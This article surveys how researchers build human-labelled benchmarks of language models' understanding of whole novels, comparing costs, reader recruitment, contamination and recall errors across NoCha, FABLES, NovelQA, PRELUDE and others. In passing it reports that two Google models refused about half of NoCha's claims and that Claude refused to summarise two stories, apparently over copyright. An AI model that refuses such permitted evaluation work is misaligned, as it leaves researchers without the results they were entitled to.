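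Some of the labels still rest on interpretation. One claim labelled true, about Nora Roberts's novel *Inheritance*, calls a ghost named Clover benevolent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from Anthropic, rejected the claim because the text never says so outright. The researchers defend the label by noting that Clover plays music to cheer up the heroine and tries to protect her from an evil spirit. Most readers would probably agree with the researchers, but "indisputably true" is a little strong for this claim.

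A more serious problem is that someone who hasn't read the book can't tell whether the labels are swapped. If the reader had misremembered *The Tainted Cup* and believed that Nusis succeeded, the pair would have looked just as well formed, and only another reader of the book could have caught the mistake. The researchers therefore hired second readers for six of the books, and these readers agreed with all but four of 152 labels.

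Pairing also makes the score stricter. A model receives the whole book with one claim at a time, and earns credit only if it labels both claims in a pair correctly. Random guessing would get 25% of the pairs right. One model labelled the true claim about Nusis false on the grounds that the key had not come from the chest, but did not dispute the same detail when it judged the false claim. If the researchers had scored claims separately, the model would have earned half marks despite this contradiction.

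GPT-4o labelled about 77% of single claims correctly, but it labelled both claims correctly in only 55.8% of pairs. Its totals imply that it gave both claims the same label in 258 of the 617 pairs it attempted and got both wrong in only 15. A person would usually get both claims right or both wrong, depending on whether they remembered the event correctly.

### The readers and their books

Karpinska and colleagues recruited 18 readers on Upwork, all of them women, and five volunteers. Three of the volunteers were co-authors, who each covered three books of their choice to find out how hard the task was and how long it took. All the readers had university degrees. One had a doctorate in English literature, and another was a writer who had taught college English. All but four were native English speakers from the United States or Britain.

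As in FABLES, the researchers asked people which recent books they had read, then bought copies. The collection contains 63 new books, 33 from 2023 and 30 from 2024, and four classics that serve as a public sample. At least five of the new books, including *Fourth Wing* and *The Guest*, also appear in FABLES.

Some of the readers read so many novels that they received advance copies from publishers, so they could write claims about books that had not yet been published. This makes it easier to find a book that a person has already read but no model has seen. A project that recruited reviewers of advance copies might find readers for very new books without paying them to read, though it would still have to wait for the text unless the publisher supplied it.

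New readers first trained by writing a true counterpart to a false claim that a model had written. The researchers kept the pairs that passed later checks. As a result, about 30% of the pairs in NoCha contain one model-written claim, sometimes edited, so slightly less of the benchmark is human-written than descriptions of it suggest.

### What the pairs cost

The direct payments were small:

| Work | Amount | Cost |
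|---|---|---|
| Writing the pairs | 1,001 pairs, 67 books | about $2,800 |
| Second readers | 152 claims, six books | $285 |
| Judging how much text each pair requires | 121 pairs, eight books | $242 |
| Total | | about $3,330 |

That is about $50 per book, compared with $200 in FABLES. Readers earned $3 to $5 per pair and wrote six to ten pairs an hour, so 15 pairs took 1.5 to 2.5 hours. FABLES readers needed about 11 hours per book because they had to find quotations on topics that the models had chosen. NoCha readers had to write only short explanations and could stick to the parts of the book they remembered well, which probably made their labels more accurate as well as quicker to produce.

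The $2,800 works out at $2.80 per pair, slightly below the lowest rate, probably because volunteers wrote some of the pairs. If the nine books that the authors covered had the average of 15 pairs each, about 135 pairs were free and the other 866 cost $3.23 each. That falls between the two standard rates on the consent form, $3.00 per pair ($45 for 15) and $3.33 per pair ($100 for 30).

Having a second reader check a pair cost more than having the first reader write it. The second readers checked 76 pairs for $285, or $3.75 per pair. At that rate, checking the whole benchmark would have cost about $3,750, more than the project paid its readers in total. The researchers would also have had to find a second reader for each of the other 61 books.

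The budget leaves out the researchers' own time. Two of them reviewed every pair at least three times, during the writing and again at the end, and asked the readers about anything unclear. Karpinska and colleagues estimate that this took each of the two about 160 hours. At the pace the readers reported, they spent between 100 and 167 hours in total writing the pairs, so the review took two to three times as long as the writing. At the readers' rates of $18 to $30 an hour, the researchers' 320 hours would have cost $5,760 to $9,600.

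Supervision took 19 minutes per pair, including correspondence, which qualifies the claim that pairs take little work to check. Reading all 67 books, at 8 to 10 hours each, would still have taken each researcher 536 to 670 hours, three to four times as long as the checking.

Running the models cost about $8,000, more than twice what the readers received, because the program submitted the entire book again for every claim and the developers charged for each token. Claude 3 Opus alone cost $3,350, about as much as all the payments to readers, while GPT-4o cost $640. The researchers spent another $3,000 or so testing different wordings of the instructions on ten books. This was apparently on top of the $8,000, since the costs they list for individual models already add up to roughly that amount. A project that tests several models may therefore spend more on running them than on paying readers.

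The largest saving was the reading itself. Using the same 8 to 10 hours per book, and paying $18 to $30 an hour, the project would have spent between

67 × 8 × $18 = $9,648

and

67 × 10 × $30 = $20,100

on reading alone. The total for human work would have risen from $3,330 to somewhere between $13,000 and $23,400, still without the researchers' time. With the original $3,330, the project could have covered between 9 and 17 books.

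These figures slightly overstate how much people had read for their own reasons. The three authors may have read some of their nine books for the project, and one second reader, a volunteer, certainly did.

### Why a book yields only 10 to 15 good pairs

The researchers originally wanted more pairs from each book, but good ones became much harder to write after the first 10 to 15. They don't say why. One likely reason is that a novel has a limited number of developments that connect distant parts of the story, and once a reader has used those, only minor details remain. The standard pay fits this pattern, since a reader earned $45 for the first 15 pairs and $55 for the second 15.

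The limit varies by book. The average is 15 pairs, but Catherine Chidgey's *Pet* has 46 and five other books have at least 30. Those six supply more than a fifth of the benchmark. Two books have only four pairs. Some books have fewer than ten because their readers had no time to write more, so a low count doesn't always mean that a reader ran out of material.

Such a low limit would be expensive for a project that pays people to read. Nine hours of reading at $24 an hour, the middle of NoCha's range, costs $216. That would add less than $2 to each of the roughly 121 judgements FABLES collected per book, but $14.40 to each of 15 pairs, several times what a reader charges to write one. This design therefore depends even more than FABLES did on people who have already read the books. To enlarge the benchmark much, a team also has to find more books, because giving the same readers more hours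 would add few pairs.

In *CLIPPER*, Pham, Chang and Iyyer (2025) had models write 19,000 claims about older books, working from chapter outlines instead of the full text. Each claim cost about $0.05, compared with about $1.70 in NoCha. But the model-written claims seem to be easier. A small model trained on them got 76% of the pairs right on a test of the same kind and only 32% on NoCha. Some of that gap must come from its training on thousands of claims in the same style as the first test. Pham and colleagues also point out that the claims in NoCha, which were written by people who had read the books, often depend on details that an outline leaves out.

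### Adding new books

The pairs can be reused indefinitely, but they are a good test only while the books are absent from models' training data. Karpinska and colleagues keep the pairs private, partly because of copyright and partly so that developers can't train on them. Developers can still train on the novels, so the team needs newer books to tell whether a higher score comes from better reading or from training data.

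They had already collected about ten more books by the time they wrote the paper. For these, they hired only the readers who had written the best claims in the first round, and focused more on claims that depend on long stretches of text. According to the NoCha benchmark's page, *A Novel Challenge for long-context language models*, the team added 164 pairs from 13 books in November 2024, bringing the total to 1,165 pairs from 80 books.

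The new books average fewer than 13 pairs each, within the range of 10 to 15 suggested in the first round. At the original rates, writing the pairs would have cost about $490 to $820. If supervision still took 19 minutes per pair, the researchers would have needed about 52 hours for the update, which enlarged the benchmark by a sixth.

To save money, the team ran the new pairs only on models that had scored above chance on the original ones. If several models from one family qualified, it tested only the latest version. Because the pairs are private, other researchers can't run the test, and developers who want a model on the leaderboard have to ask the team, which welcomes donated credit for running it. The small team therefore has to recruit new readers and also pay for testing new models, or find someone who will.

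### Scores since 2024

In the summer of 2024, GPT-4o had the best score at 55.8%, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 49.4%. None of the five models with publicly available weights did better than chance. The second readers correctly labelled about 97% of the claims they checked.

By February 2025, the best score had risen to 67.4%, which Pham and colleagues still described as far below human performance. It belonged to o1-preview, an OpenAI model that works through a problem at length before answering. Models have improved a great deal since then. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's o3 achieves near-perfect performance on long context benchmark* that o3, a later OpenAI model, got every question right at a length of 128,000 tokens on Fiction.LiveBench, another test of how well models understand long stories. Fiction.LiveBench uses different questions, so its results can't be converted into NoCha scores,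 but they make it likely that 67.4% was soon out of date.

Even scores from the same month are hard to compare, because the models attempted different books. GPT-4o could take in only 128,000 tokens, and many of the books were longer than that, so it attempted 617 of the 1,001 pairs. Two Google models could take in every book but refused about half the claims, probably because of copyright. The six commercial models had only 354 answered pairs in common, and GPT-4o scored 58.2% on those. A project with a small budget could waste less of its readers' work by checking that the models it plans to test can take in a book before asking anyone to write about it.

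## Using well-known books that many people have read

Second readers are much easier to find for famous novels than for new ones. In the earlier example, one keen reader in fifty had read a title, and the chance of finding a second reader in a pool of 14 was 23%. If one in five had read it, the chance would be about 95%.

Old books are also easier to share. Once a novel is out of copyright, researchers can publish its full text with their questions, so anyone can run the test. This is why NoCha's public sample consists of four classics.

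The price is contamination, which is far more likely with famous books than with new ones.

### Students and the novels they had studied

*NovelQA* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,305 questions about 89 novels in English, including *Robinson Crusoe*, *Mansfield Park* and *Murder on the Orient Express*. Sixty-five of the novels are in the public domain and 24 are still in copyright. The researchers released all the questions but only the public-domain novels, and kept the answers private so that developers could not train on them.

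Most of the question writers were students of English at local universities, used to reading novels closely and writing essays about them. Each student picked novels they had already read and understood, and the researchers accepted those that were long enough and had a well-developed story. A student usually wrote 20 to 30 questions per novel.

About half the questions came from templates. The researchers had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 and found them weak on information spread over several chapters and on details that don't matter to the main theme, so they designed the templates to test those weaknesses. Many templates were about how often something happens, and students filled in the characters and the action, as in "How many times has Kitty kissed Walter?" for *The Painted Veil*. For the other half, the students wrote any difficult questions they could think of.

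Students earned $1.11 to $1.39 per question and could write five or six an hour. That comes to $5.56 to $8.34 an hour, two to three times the local minimum wage. The whole collection cost about $3,500, or $39 per book.

Three of the researchers then checked whether the questions were accurate, clear and hard enough, and kept 79.4% of them, so the students must have written about 2,900. At the top rate, the 2,305 accepted questions would have cost only $3,204, so the project probably paid for rejected ones too. Writing 2,900 questions at the stated pace takes 480 to 580 hours, which would have cost $8,700 to $17,400 at NoCha's hourly rates. The low price is therefore largely due to local wages.

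The fame of the books helped most with checking. Most of the students attended the same university and took some of the same courses, so several had read the same novels. The researchers asked students to answer 100 questions about five novels, all written by other people. The students got 90% right when answering in their own words and 97% right when choosing from four options. Each novel took them at most two to three hours, or about nine minutes per question.

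Five novels out of 89 is a small share, no better than the six out of 67 in NoCha. Second readers were available, but each check took time. A project can instead assign at least two people to each novel from the start. *LFED* (2024), a set of 1,304 questions about fiction, did this with crowdworkers. They had trouble agreeing on whether a question was about a character's behaviour, the relation between events or the plot. They were disagreeing about how to classify questions rather than what happens in a book, but with one annotator per novel this would have gone unnoticed.

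### What the models already knew

Wang and colleagues also asked the models the questions without giving them the novels. GPT-4 chose the right option 61% of the time, compared with 72% when it had the text. Guessing would have scored 25%, so GPT-4 achieved about three quarters of its improvement over guessing without the text. When it had to answer in its own words, where lucky guesses are much less likely, it got 34% right without the text and 47% with it.

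These figures slightly understate how useful the text was. GPT-4 could take in 128,000 tokens, but the novels averaged more than 200,000, so the researchers cut off the ends of the longer ones. When the evidence was in the first 100,000 tokens, the model chose the right option 83% of the time. When the evidence came later, and so had often been cut, the model was right 59% of the time, about the same as its overall score without the book.

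*PRELUDE* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for the four classics in NoCha, *Anne of Green Gables*, *Little Women*, *The Great Gatsby* and *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*. Without the text, GPT-4o correctly labelled 80% of the claims about these books, slightly more than the 77% it managed on NoCha as a whole with the full books. The claims about the classics may be easier, but if a model can do this well without the text, the test can't show much about how well it reads.

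A model may also rely on memory when it summarizes a well-known book. Besides their 40 new books, Wu and colleagues tested their model on BookSum, a collection of older books with existing summaries, and could not rule out that some of this material was in GPT-3's training data. They read the model's intermediate summaries and concluded that the final ones mostly reflected the structure of the books, not memory. They could check this because their model worked in stages, whereas a model that reads a book in one go produces no intermediate summaries to inspect.

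Choosing a recent book is a weaker safeguard when the book belongs to a popular series. NoCha includes Sarah J. Maas's *House of Flame and Shadow*, published in January 2024, the third volume of a series that began in 2020 with *House of Earth and Blood*, one of the 40 books in OpenAI's test. The training data of a model trained in 2023 could not include the third volume, but it could include the first two and what fans wrote about them, which cover the invented world, the main characters and their family ties. The model might then judge some claims without the new text, or bring a character from an earlier volume into a summary where that character doesn't belong. NoCha requires every claim to be decidable from the one book, which makes the test fair to a model with no training on the series, but a model trained on the earlier volumes still has an advantage.

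### Renaming the characters and withholding the text

Some researchers try to disguise famous novels by replacing the main names, as in InfiniteBench, a 2024 collection of tests on very long texts. When Karpinska and colleagues showed GPT-4-Turbo excerpts from these altered novels, it recognised the originals and identified the changed names. This is unsurprising because the plot, the setting and almost all of the author's sentences were still there.

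Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4o a sample of about 100 multiple-choice questions from InfiniteBench without any text from the novels. It got 77% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Adding relevant passages raised its score only to 83%. This suggests that the new names did very little to disguise the novels, although some of the wrong options may have been easy to rule out.

A project could also rewrite the plot and the prose, but the ground truth comes from people who remember the original. Changing the book enough that the model doesn't recognize it would produce a book that nobody has read, so the project would again have to pay people to read it.

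The other common defence is the closed-book test, which Wang and colleagues ran on NovelQA. A high score is good evidence that a model knows the book, provided the questions are hard to guess. A low score does not show that the book is safe to use, because, as Karpinska and colleagues argue, even an imperfect memory can help a model once it has the text. Similarly, a person who read a novel ten years ago might fail a quiz on it but still follow the story more easily on a second reading.

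For the same reason, researchers can't correct for contamination by subtracting a model's score without the books from its score with them. GPT-4 gained 11 points on NovelQA when it had the novels. It may have half-remembered some of the extra answers and used the text only to confirm them. It might also have been able to answer many of the questions it got right from memory by reading the novels instead. The 11 points therefore measure how much the text added to what GPT-4 remembered, and a model with a worse memory could gain more without being a better reader.

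### New questions about old books

Yu and colleagues accept that models know famous books and ask about something that nobody has written about. They had the models DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o invent backstories for supporting characters in 13 books, including *The Count of Monte Cristo*, *Rebecca* and *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*. People who knew the books then judged whether each detail was consistent with the original story. This produced 795 labelled items about 40 characters.

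In one item, Faria, the learned prisoner in *The Count of Monte Cristo*, goes to Goa as a Jesuit and secretly studies an Indian medical text, which lays the groundwork for his later expertise in poisons. The annotators marked this as a contradiction because Faria never shows this expertise in the novel. In another, he enters the University of Bologna at 12. The annotators marked this as consistent because it suits his character, though the novel never mentions it. Nobody can settle items like these by finding one sentence, and the researchers estimate that 88% of the items depend on evidence from several parts of a book.

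Two of the four annotators were graduate students in literature or related fields, and the other two studied computer science. They worked only on books they had read several times and whose overall plot they could recall in reasonable detail, a stricter requirement than in FABLES, NoCha or NovelQA. They still had to consult the book when looking for contradictions. Each item took about 10 minutes, and the whole set took roughly 130 hours. At NoCha's hourly rates, that would cost between $2,400 and $4,000.

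The books' fame also caused some problems for the annotators. *Romance of the Three Kingdoms* is about real people, and an annotator who knew a general's biography could mark an item as a contradiction when it was consistent with the novel. Films and other adaptations can mislead people in the same way. After a trial round, the researchers told the annotators to judge only from the original text. They also told them to assume that nothing happened between the backstory and the start of the novel, because annotators had been inventing events to explain away contradictions.

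The annotators reached a kappa of 0.78 after training, and some of their disagreements came down to interpretation. One backstory implied that a monk in a martial arts novel was about 120 years old. Several characters in that novel are still formidable fighters past 100, and the annotators could not agree on whether 120 was too old.

For the human comparison, three people with similar backgrounds who had not worked on the labels judged 100 items from books they knew. They agreed with the labels 82% of the time, 13 points more than the most accurate model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 69%. The researchers put the human lead at more than 15%, which is true of F1, a measure that here weights performance on consistent and contradictory items equally. People scored 82 on F1, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 65. The lead is larger when the reasoning must also be sound. People met that standard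 on 79% of the items, while the systems whose reasoning the researchers checked met it on 43% to 51%.

Yu and colleagues argue that memory alone is not enough for questions like these, and their results for GPT-4o support this claim. The table compares scores achieved without the text. Its last column shows what share of the gap between guessing and human performance the model closed through memory or good guesses.

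| Test | Model | Guessing | Model without the text | People | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfiniteBench, renamed novels | GPT-4o | 25% | 77% | 100% (assumed) | 69% |
| NoCha, four classics | GPT-4o | 50% | 80% | 97% | 64% |
| NovelQA, multiple choice | GPT-4 | 25% | 61% | 97% | 50% |
| PRELUDE | GPT-4o | 50% | 56% | 82% | 19% |
| PRELUDE | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 69% | 82% | 58% |

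GPT-4o did little better than guessing on PRELUDE, although it could recall a lot about the NoCha classics. Searching the web didn't help much. OpenAI's DeepResearch, a service that searches online and writes a report, scored 63%, which suggests that existing commentary on the books doesn't contain the answers.

The last row is less encouraging because Gemini 2.5 Pro scored its 69%, the highest accuracy of any system in the study, without being given any text. When the researchers gave it the 40 passages that a search program ranked as most relevant, about 20,000 tokens, its accuracy fell to 63%. The human readers could consult the whole book, but none of the models received one, which may explain part of the human lead. For a strong model, PRELUDE seems to test reasoning about a story the model already knows. That is worth measuring, but it doesn't show whether the model can take in a new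 book. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

Questions can also be hard to answer from memory because they are about details that study guides don't record, such as how often Kitty kisses Walter. About a fifth of NovelQA's questions ask for such counts, and GPT-4 got only 21% of them right when answering in its own words, even when given the text. In *Tagging-Augmented Generation*, Pal, Hovsepian and colleagues (2025) later shortened the novels to fit Claude 3.7 Sonnet and tested it on the 1,035 questions that remained. It correctly answered 90% of the questions that depend on a single passage, but only 57% of those that combine information from several places. In the full set, more than half of the questions that combine information ask for counts.

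Karpinska and colleagues object that counting how often a character does something requires no inference about what the author left unsaid. Someone who has read *The Painted Veil* probably couldn't say from memory how many kisses it contains and would have to go through the text and count. For questions like that, a project gains little from hiring someone who already knows the book.

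## Cutting the reading: authors, short texts, excerpts and machine help

FABLES cost $200 per book even though its readers had already finished the novels. Other projects have avoided a full reading by asking authors about their own stories, using short stories or the openings of novels, asking people to judge a summary without the book, or having models do the reading. These methods save many hours, but most of them don't produce human judgements about whole novels.

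### Asking the author

Authors know their own stories better than hired readers do, and researchers don't have to pay them to read. Subbiah, Zhang and colleagues (2024) recruited nine writers for *Reading Subtext* through creative writing mailing lists, posts on X and direct emails. Eight had a writing degree and seven had published before. Four supplied the maximum of five stories each and the other five supplied one each, for a total of 25.

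None of the stories had appeared online. This avoids contamination more thoroughly than choosing a new novel, because nobody can have reviewed or discussed an unpublished story. The researchers also measured perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts each next token of a text, where 1 is a perfect score. A small version of Meta's Llama 2 scored 1.3 on the first chapter of *Pride and Prejudice*, which was in its training data, and between 9.2 and 21.6 on the new stories.

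GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and a larger Llama 2 summarised the stories, though Claude refused two of them. The writers rated each summary of their own work from 1 to 4 for coverage, faithfulness, coherence and analysis, then ranked the three. Seven of the nine also highlighted individual errors. The ratings cost $1,250, or $50 per story, and the highlighting cost another $1,150.

The writers took about 5 to 10 minutes to rate the summaries of one story. The researchers needed 60 to 90 minutes to read the story and do the same. The stories averaged about 3,200 words, which takes 12 minutes to read at Brysbaert's speed for fiction, so the researchers probably spent most of the extra time checking the summaries against an unfamiliar text.

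The writers were fast, but their $50 fee per story was more than the $25 to $37.50 a stranger would have cost at $25 an hour. The fee also paid for the use of an unpublished story. The writers took a risk in lending their stories, because the researchers had to send them to OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face to run the models, and relied on those companies' promises not to train on the stories.

Authors can also say what they meant. In one story, the narrator says on a mountain top, "The cold settled into me", by which the author meant that the narrator died there. When a summary described the narrator as having decided to stay at the summit, the author marked this as an error. Another reader might have missed the death too. However, an author's meaning may not be on the page, and a summary could lose marks for missing an idea that most readers would also miss. The ratings come only from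 the authors, so they can't show how often this happened.

Little material is available because few writers have many good stories that are finished but unpublished, and some of those who do won't let AI companies process them. For a full-length book, a project could approach novelists shortly before publication. Reviewers with advance copies, like some of NoCha's readers, could then give a second opinion.

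### Short stories instead of novels

Paying strangers to read a text is affordable when it takes only half an hour. *SQuALITY* used 100 science fiction stories of 3,000 to 6,000 words, which took 20 to 40 minutes each to read. The stories date from the 1930s to the 1970s and come from Project Gutenberg, an online library of books that anyone may share.

For each story, one writer wrote four questions that could not be answered from a single paragraph. A fifth question, the same for every story, asked for the plot. Four writers, including the one who wrote the questions, read the story and answered each question in 75 to 500 words. This gave 20 summaries per story and 2,000 in total.

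The writers then reviewed each other's work. Each one marked typing mistakes and factual errors in the other three writers' answers, ranked them and suggested improvements. This took 20 to 30 minutes because the reviewers already knew the story. The researchers employed 11 freelancers from Upwork, where they hired the best third of the people who completed a paid trial, and seven students. An average freelancer earned the following per story:

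| Payment | Amount |
|---|---|
| Writing five summaries | $13.00 |
| Bonus for summaries that other writers ranked highly | $6.25 |
| Reviewing 15 summaries | $8.00 |
| Bonus for rankings that matched the combined ranking | $5.57 |
| Total | $32.82 |

That is $6.56 per summary, close to the researchers' figure of about $6. More than a third of the money depended on the other writers' rankings, which gave writers a reason to work carefully even though no researcher read every story to check. Reviewers matched the combined ranking on 76% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The 76% is somewhat inflated because each reviewer's own ranking counted towards the combined one.

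At $6 per summary, a story cost about $120. FABLES paid $200 for a novel well over ten times as long, so switching to short stories saves less than the difference in length suggests. However, each story had four readers, while most FABLES books had only one.

Short stories can't show whether a model keeps track of events over hundreds of pages. These stories are also a poor choice for ruling out contamination. Subbiah and colleagues think models have probably memorised them, since they come from Project Gutenberg.

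### Reading only the opening

A project can use new novels and still keep the reading short by taking only an excerpt from each. *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'* (Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues, 2026) studied whether keen readers prefer human or machine translations of fiction, using openings of about 8,000 words from 15 novels. The novels, five each in French, Polish and Japanese, had English translations published in 2025 or 2026. The 15 readers came from Upwork and said they read between 12 and 120 books a year. Each covered two novels, so every novel had two readers.

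A reader read the whole excerpt in one translation and answered questions about it, then did the same with the other translation and compared the two. After a day's break, the reader reread both versions in passages of about 300 words, highlighting good and bad phrases and choosing the better version of each passage.

The work took about four hours per book and paid $110, or $27.50 an hour. With bonuses and Upwork's fees, the study cost about $4,000, or $267 per novel. At nine hours per translation, reading two translations of a full novel would take about 18 hours and cost $495 at the same wage. For 15 novels with two readers each, the reading alone would have cost $14,850.

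Excerpts also make it easier to check that people have done the reading. A program recorded the readers' time on screen and detected unusually fast scrolling. The researchers replaced two people who had read too fast and written too little in their comments. FABLES and NoCha had no such record because their readers had read the books before they applied.

Readers preferred the human translation in 522 of 772 passage comparisons and in 19 of 30 comparisons of whole excerpts, though the result for whole excerpts could be due to chance. Each novel had two readers, who preferred the same version of the excerpt for only six of the 15 novels, slightly fewer than expected by chance. They agreed on about 64% of the passages. When two readers disagree about a plot claim, one of them has made a mistake, but readers can prefer different translations without either being wrong, so a second reader can't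 confirm the first reader's preference.

Ferstler and colleagues used only openings because of copyright and cost, and they kept no more than 10% of any book. An opening introduces the characters, and nothing in it can depend on events 300 pages earlier. If a machine translation renders a recurring phrase differently in later chapters, someone who has read only the opening won't know. Excerpts are a reasonable way to study style, but someone who has read only 30 pages can't judge whether a summary gets the ending right.

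### Judging the summary without the book

For *BooookScore*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked people to judge summaries of books they had not read. GPT-4 summarised 100 recent books in two ways, and four experienced proofreaders from Upwork checked whether the 200 summaries were coherent. They highlighted every confusing passage and wrote a question about it. When one summary mentioned a "mysterious man", for example, the proofreader asked who he was.

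Each proofreader later checked marks on summaries that someone else had annotated. Some of the marks were made by GPT-4, which the researchers wanted to use in place of people. The table shows what each kind of work cost.

| Work | Amount | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| People marking confusing passages | 200 summaries | $3,000, or $15 per summary |
| People checking the marks | 100 summaries, 1,659 marks | $418.85 ($1.70 per summary plus $0.15 per mark) |
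| GPT-4 marking confusing passages | about 1,300 summaries | $6,021, or about $4.60 per summary |

Marking a summary took a person about half an hour, so judging coherence cost more than a third as much as judging accuracy did in FABLES, where readers who already knew the novels earned $40 per summary. Using proofreaders saved far more when compared with paying people to read the books, which averaged 190,000 tokens.

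A proofreader who hasn't read the book can't detect a false plot point if it fits with the rest of the summary. For example, Claude 2 misidentified the mother of Hari, a character in Janika Oza's novel *A History of Burning*. The claim is clear, so a proofreader has no reason to highlight it. A summary could describe an entirely invented plot and still get a perfect score for coherence.

Proofreaders can also object to something that is correct. For example, they might object that a summary doesn't say who a mysterious man is, when the novel never reveals it. The four proofreaders accepted about 80% of each other's marks and 78% of GPT-4's, but none of them could check the marks against the books.

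Subbiah and colleagues later compared the automatic version's scores with coherence ratings from the writers whose stories were summarized, and found no significant correlation. The automatic version gave the three models nearly identical averages, between 0.93 and 0.95 out of 1, although the writers rated Llama 2's summaries clearly lower. The texts were short stories, so the result may not carry over to novels, but it suggests that people who know a story judge even the coherence of a summary differently.

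### Letting a model read the book

*CNNSum* (Wei, Yan and colleagues, 2024) used models for most of the reading and people to write the final text. The project needed reference summaries for 695 stretches of consecutive chapters, each about 16,000 to 128,000 tokens long, from 76 Chinese novels. Commercial models first wrote a synopsis of every chapter. A team of 23 annotators then read the synopses, chose the main events and rewrote them as a summary of at most 500 or 600 words.

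The method did not require anyone to read a whole book. When annotators noticed a conflict, they asked a model to find the original passage and then corrected the mistake themselves. An error that conflicted with nothing could end up in the reference summary, and an event missing from the synopsis would probably be missing there too. OpenAI's raters had the same problem in 2021 when they checked summaries of summaries. A second annotator reviewed the 310 longest samples for consistency, but would not reliably catch such errors without going back to the novel.

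Wei and colleagues also told the annotators to stick to the plot and avoid commentary, then scored models mainly by how closely their wording matched the reference summaries. OpenAI's GPT-4o tended to add commentary, and it scored well below the other companies' commercial models. Part of that gap reflects the researchers' choice about what a summary should contain.

*SagaScale* (2026) uses material from outside the novels to generate its questions. People can check a question and its answer against that material without reading the book, but they depend on the material being correct.

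HAMLET, the 2025 evaluation framework that hid test questions among its crowdworkers' tasks, covers 16 novels and also automates the scoring. Its developers report over 90% agreement with human experts at one twenty-fifth of the cost. The same saving would have cut FABLES's payments to readers from $200 to $8 per book.

As with the second readers in FABLES, high agreement is weaker evidence of reliability when most of the answers are the same. It also matters whether the experts have read the whole book, because they can't tell from a single passage what a summary has left out.

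*Reading Subtext* provides a stricter test because the writers who judged the summaries knew their own stories completely. Subbiah and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Claude the full stories and asked them the same four questions about each summary that the writers had answered. Claude gave 85% of the summaries top marks for faithfulness, while the writers gave top marks to 27%. GPT-4's ratings were closer to the writers', but their highest correlation, on coverage, was only 0.46.

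Those models date from 2023, but a much newer one also disagreed with human readers in the translation study. Ferstler and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro score the passages by answering a set of questions about translation quality. It gave the machine translations an average of 0.996 and the human ones 0.920, although the readers had preferred the human versions about two to one. The machine translations had an advantage on this test because the translation system had used another model and an adapted version of the same questions to decide which passages to revise.

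## What readers forget and misremember

Most of the readers in FABLES and NoCha judged books they had finished some time before, so they could make recall errors, which are wrong judgements caused by forgetting or misremembering the book. Researchers have documented very few of these errors, partly because only another person who knows the book can notice one.

### The mistakes that second readers revealed

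NoCha's second readers disagreed with four of the 152 labels they checked, and Karpinska and colleagues traced these mismatches to two mistakes.

A second reader made one of these errors by misremembering a detail that appears only once in a novel. The main characters had been together for three years but engaged for only two. The reader marked the claim of a three-year engagement true and the claim of a two-year engagement false, although the original labels for both were right.

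An original reader made the other mistake, in claims about *The Great Gatsby*, by confusing the book with the film. In this case the labels in the dataset were wrong, so the researchers rechecked all their claims about the four classics. They did not expect the same problem with the new novels, which were too recent to have been filmed.

The four mismatches mean that readers disagreed on 2.6% of the labels, but the share of wrong labels in NoCha is probably lower. If each mistake accounts for two mismatches, the original readers were wrong about 2 of the 152 claims, or 1.3%, and the second readers were wrong about another 2. Karpinska and colleagues report human accuracy of 97.4%, which counts the second reader's correct answers about *Gatsby* as errors. Counting those answers as correct would raise it to 98.7%. Neither accuracy figure accounts for claims that two readers misremembered in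 the same way.

Disagreements in FABLES are harder to interpret. Second readers differed from the first on 10 of 115 claims (8.7%), more than three times the rate in NoCha. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in judgement rather than memory. NoCha's readers had only two labels to choose from, and the claims were written to be indisputable. FABLES readers had four labels, so two people could remember a scene identically and still disagree over whether it supports a claim fully or only in part.

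Kim and colleagues do not say what the ten disagreements were about, but readers' reasons for rejecting claims show how both memory and judgement can lead to disagreement. One summary described a brief affair between Maggie, the retired spy, and a doctor called Danny. The reader rejected this because the two are married in the book, and a second reader could only have disagreed by missing or forgetting the marriage. Another summary described a character called Forest as torn between protecting Iris and confronting his past. The reader didn't think Forest made any real effort to confront it, but someone who remembered the book perfectly might think he did.

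Kim and colleagues classified about 37% of the rejections as resting on something the book states directly and 7% as subjective. Half required indirect reasoning. In these cases it is hard to separate memory from judgement, because a reader who has forgotten one scene may reason well from the others and still reach the wrong conclusion.

They also checked whether each reader judged consistently. For five randomly chosen books, they compared the first and last of the five summaries each reader had judged. Of 127 claims in the first summaries, 46 had an equivalent in the last. For example, two summaries of *Wildfire* described how Aurora suffers from her father's lack of interest in her. The readers gave both versions the same label in all 46 cases, although they had judged three other summaries in between.

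If readers had differed from themselves as often as they differed from each other, about four of the 46 labels would have changed, and the chance of no change would have been under 2%. This suggests that readers disagree mainly because of lasting differences in what they remember or how they judge, rather than momentary carelessness. But a consistent label can still be wrong, since someone who wrongly believes that a couple were engaged for three years will probably believe it both times. Readers may also have remembered their first label.

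### What people remember of a novel

The best evidence on memory for names and plot comes from *Very long‐term retention of a novel* (Stanhope, Cohen and Conway, 1993), which tested 140 people who had studied Charles Dickens's *Hard Times* at university between 3 and 39 months earlier. They described their most vivid memory of the book, listed the characters' names and roles, and took a test in which they verified facts about the story. The test resembles what readers do in FABLES and NoCha.

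The former students forgot names and roles quickly in the first few months, names faster than roles, and then their memory levelled off with some knowledge intact. They remembered important events better than minor ones. Their confidence also declined over time, but they could generally tell which of their answers were right.

Kim and colleagues generated their summaries in February 2024, and most of the books had come out during 2023, so a prior reader could have finished one anywhere from a few days to about a year earlier. That period includes the months when readers forget names fastest. People who read a novel for pleasure may also remember less than students who had to write an essay about it.

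Over longer periods, people forget novels surprisingly slowly. Doolen and Radvansky (2021), in *A novel study*, found only a shallow decline in memory for four novels over several years. In their first experiment, 230 people at the University of Notre Dame each answered 96 multiple-choice questions about *Lord of the Flies*, *To Kill a Mockingbird*, *The Scarlet Letter* or *1984*, which many had read in high school. They remembered characters and activities better than the timing or order of events, and the beginning of a novel better than later parts. Their interest in the book made no difference, so a project can't assume that readers who loved a novel will remember it well.

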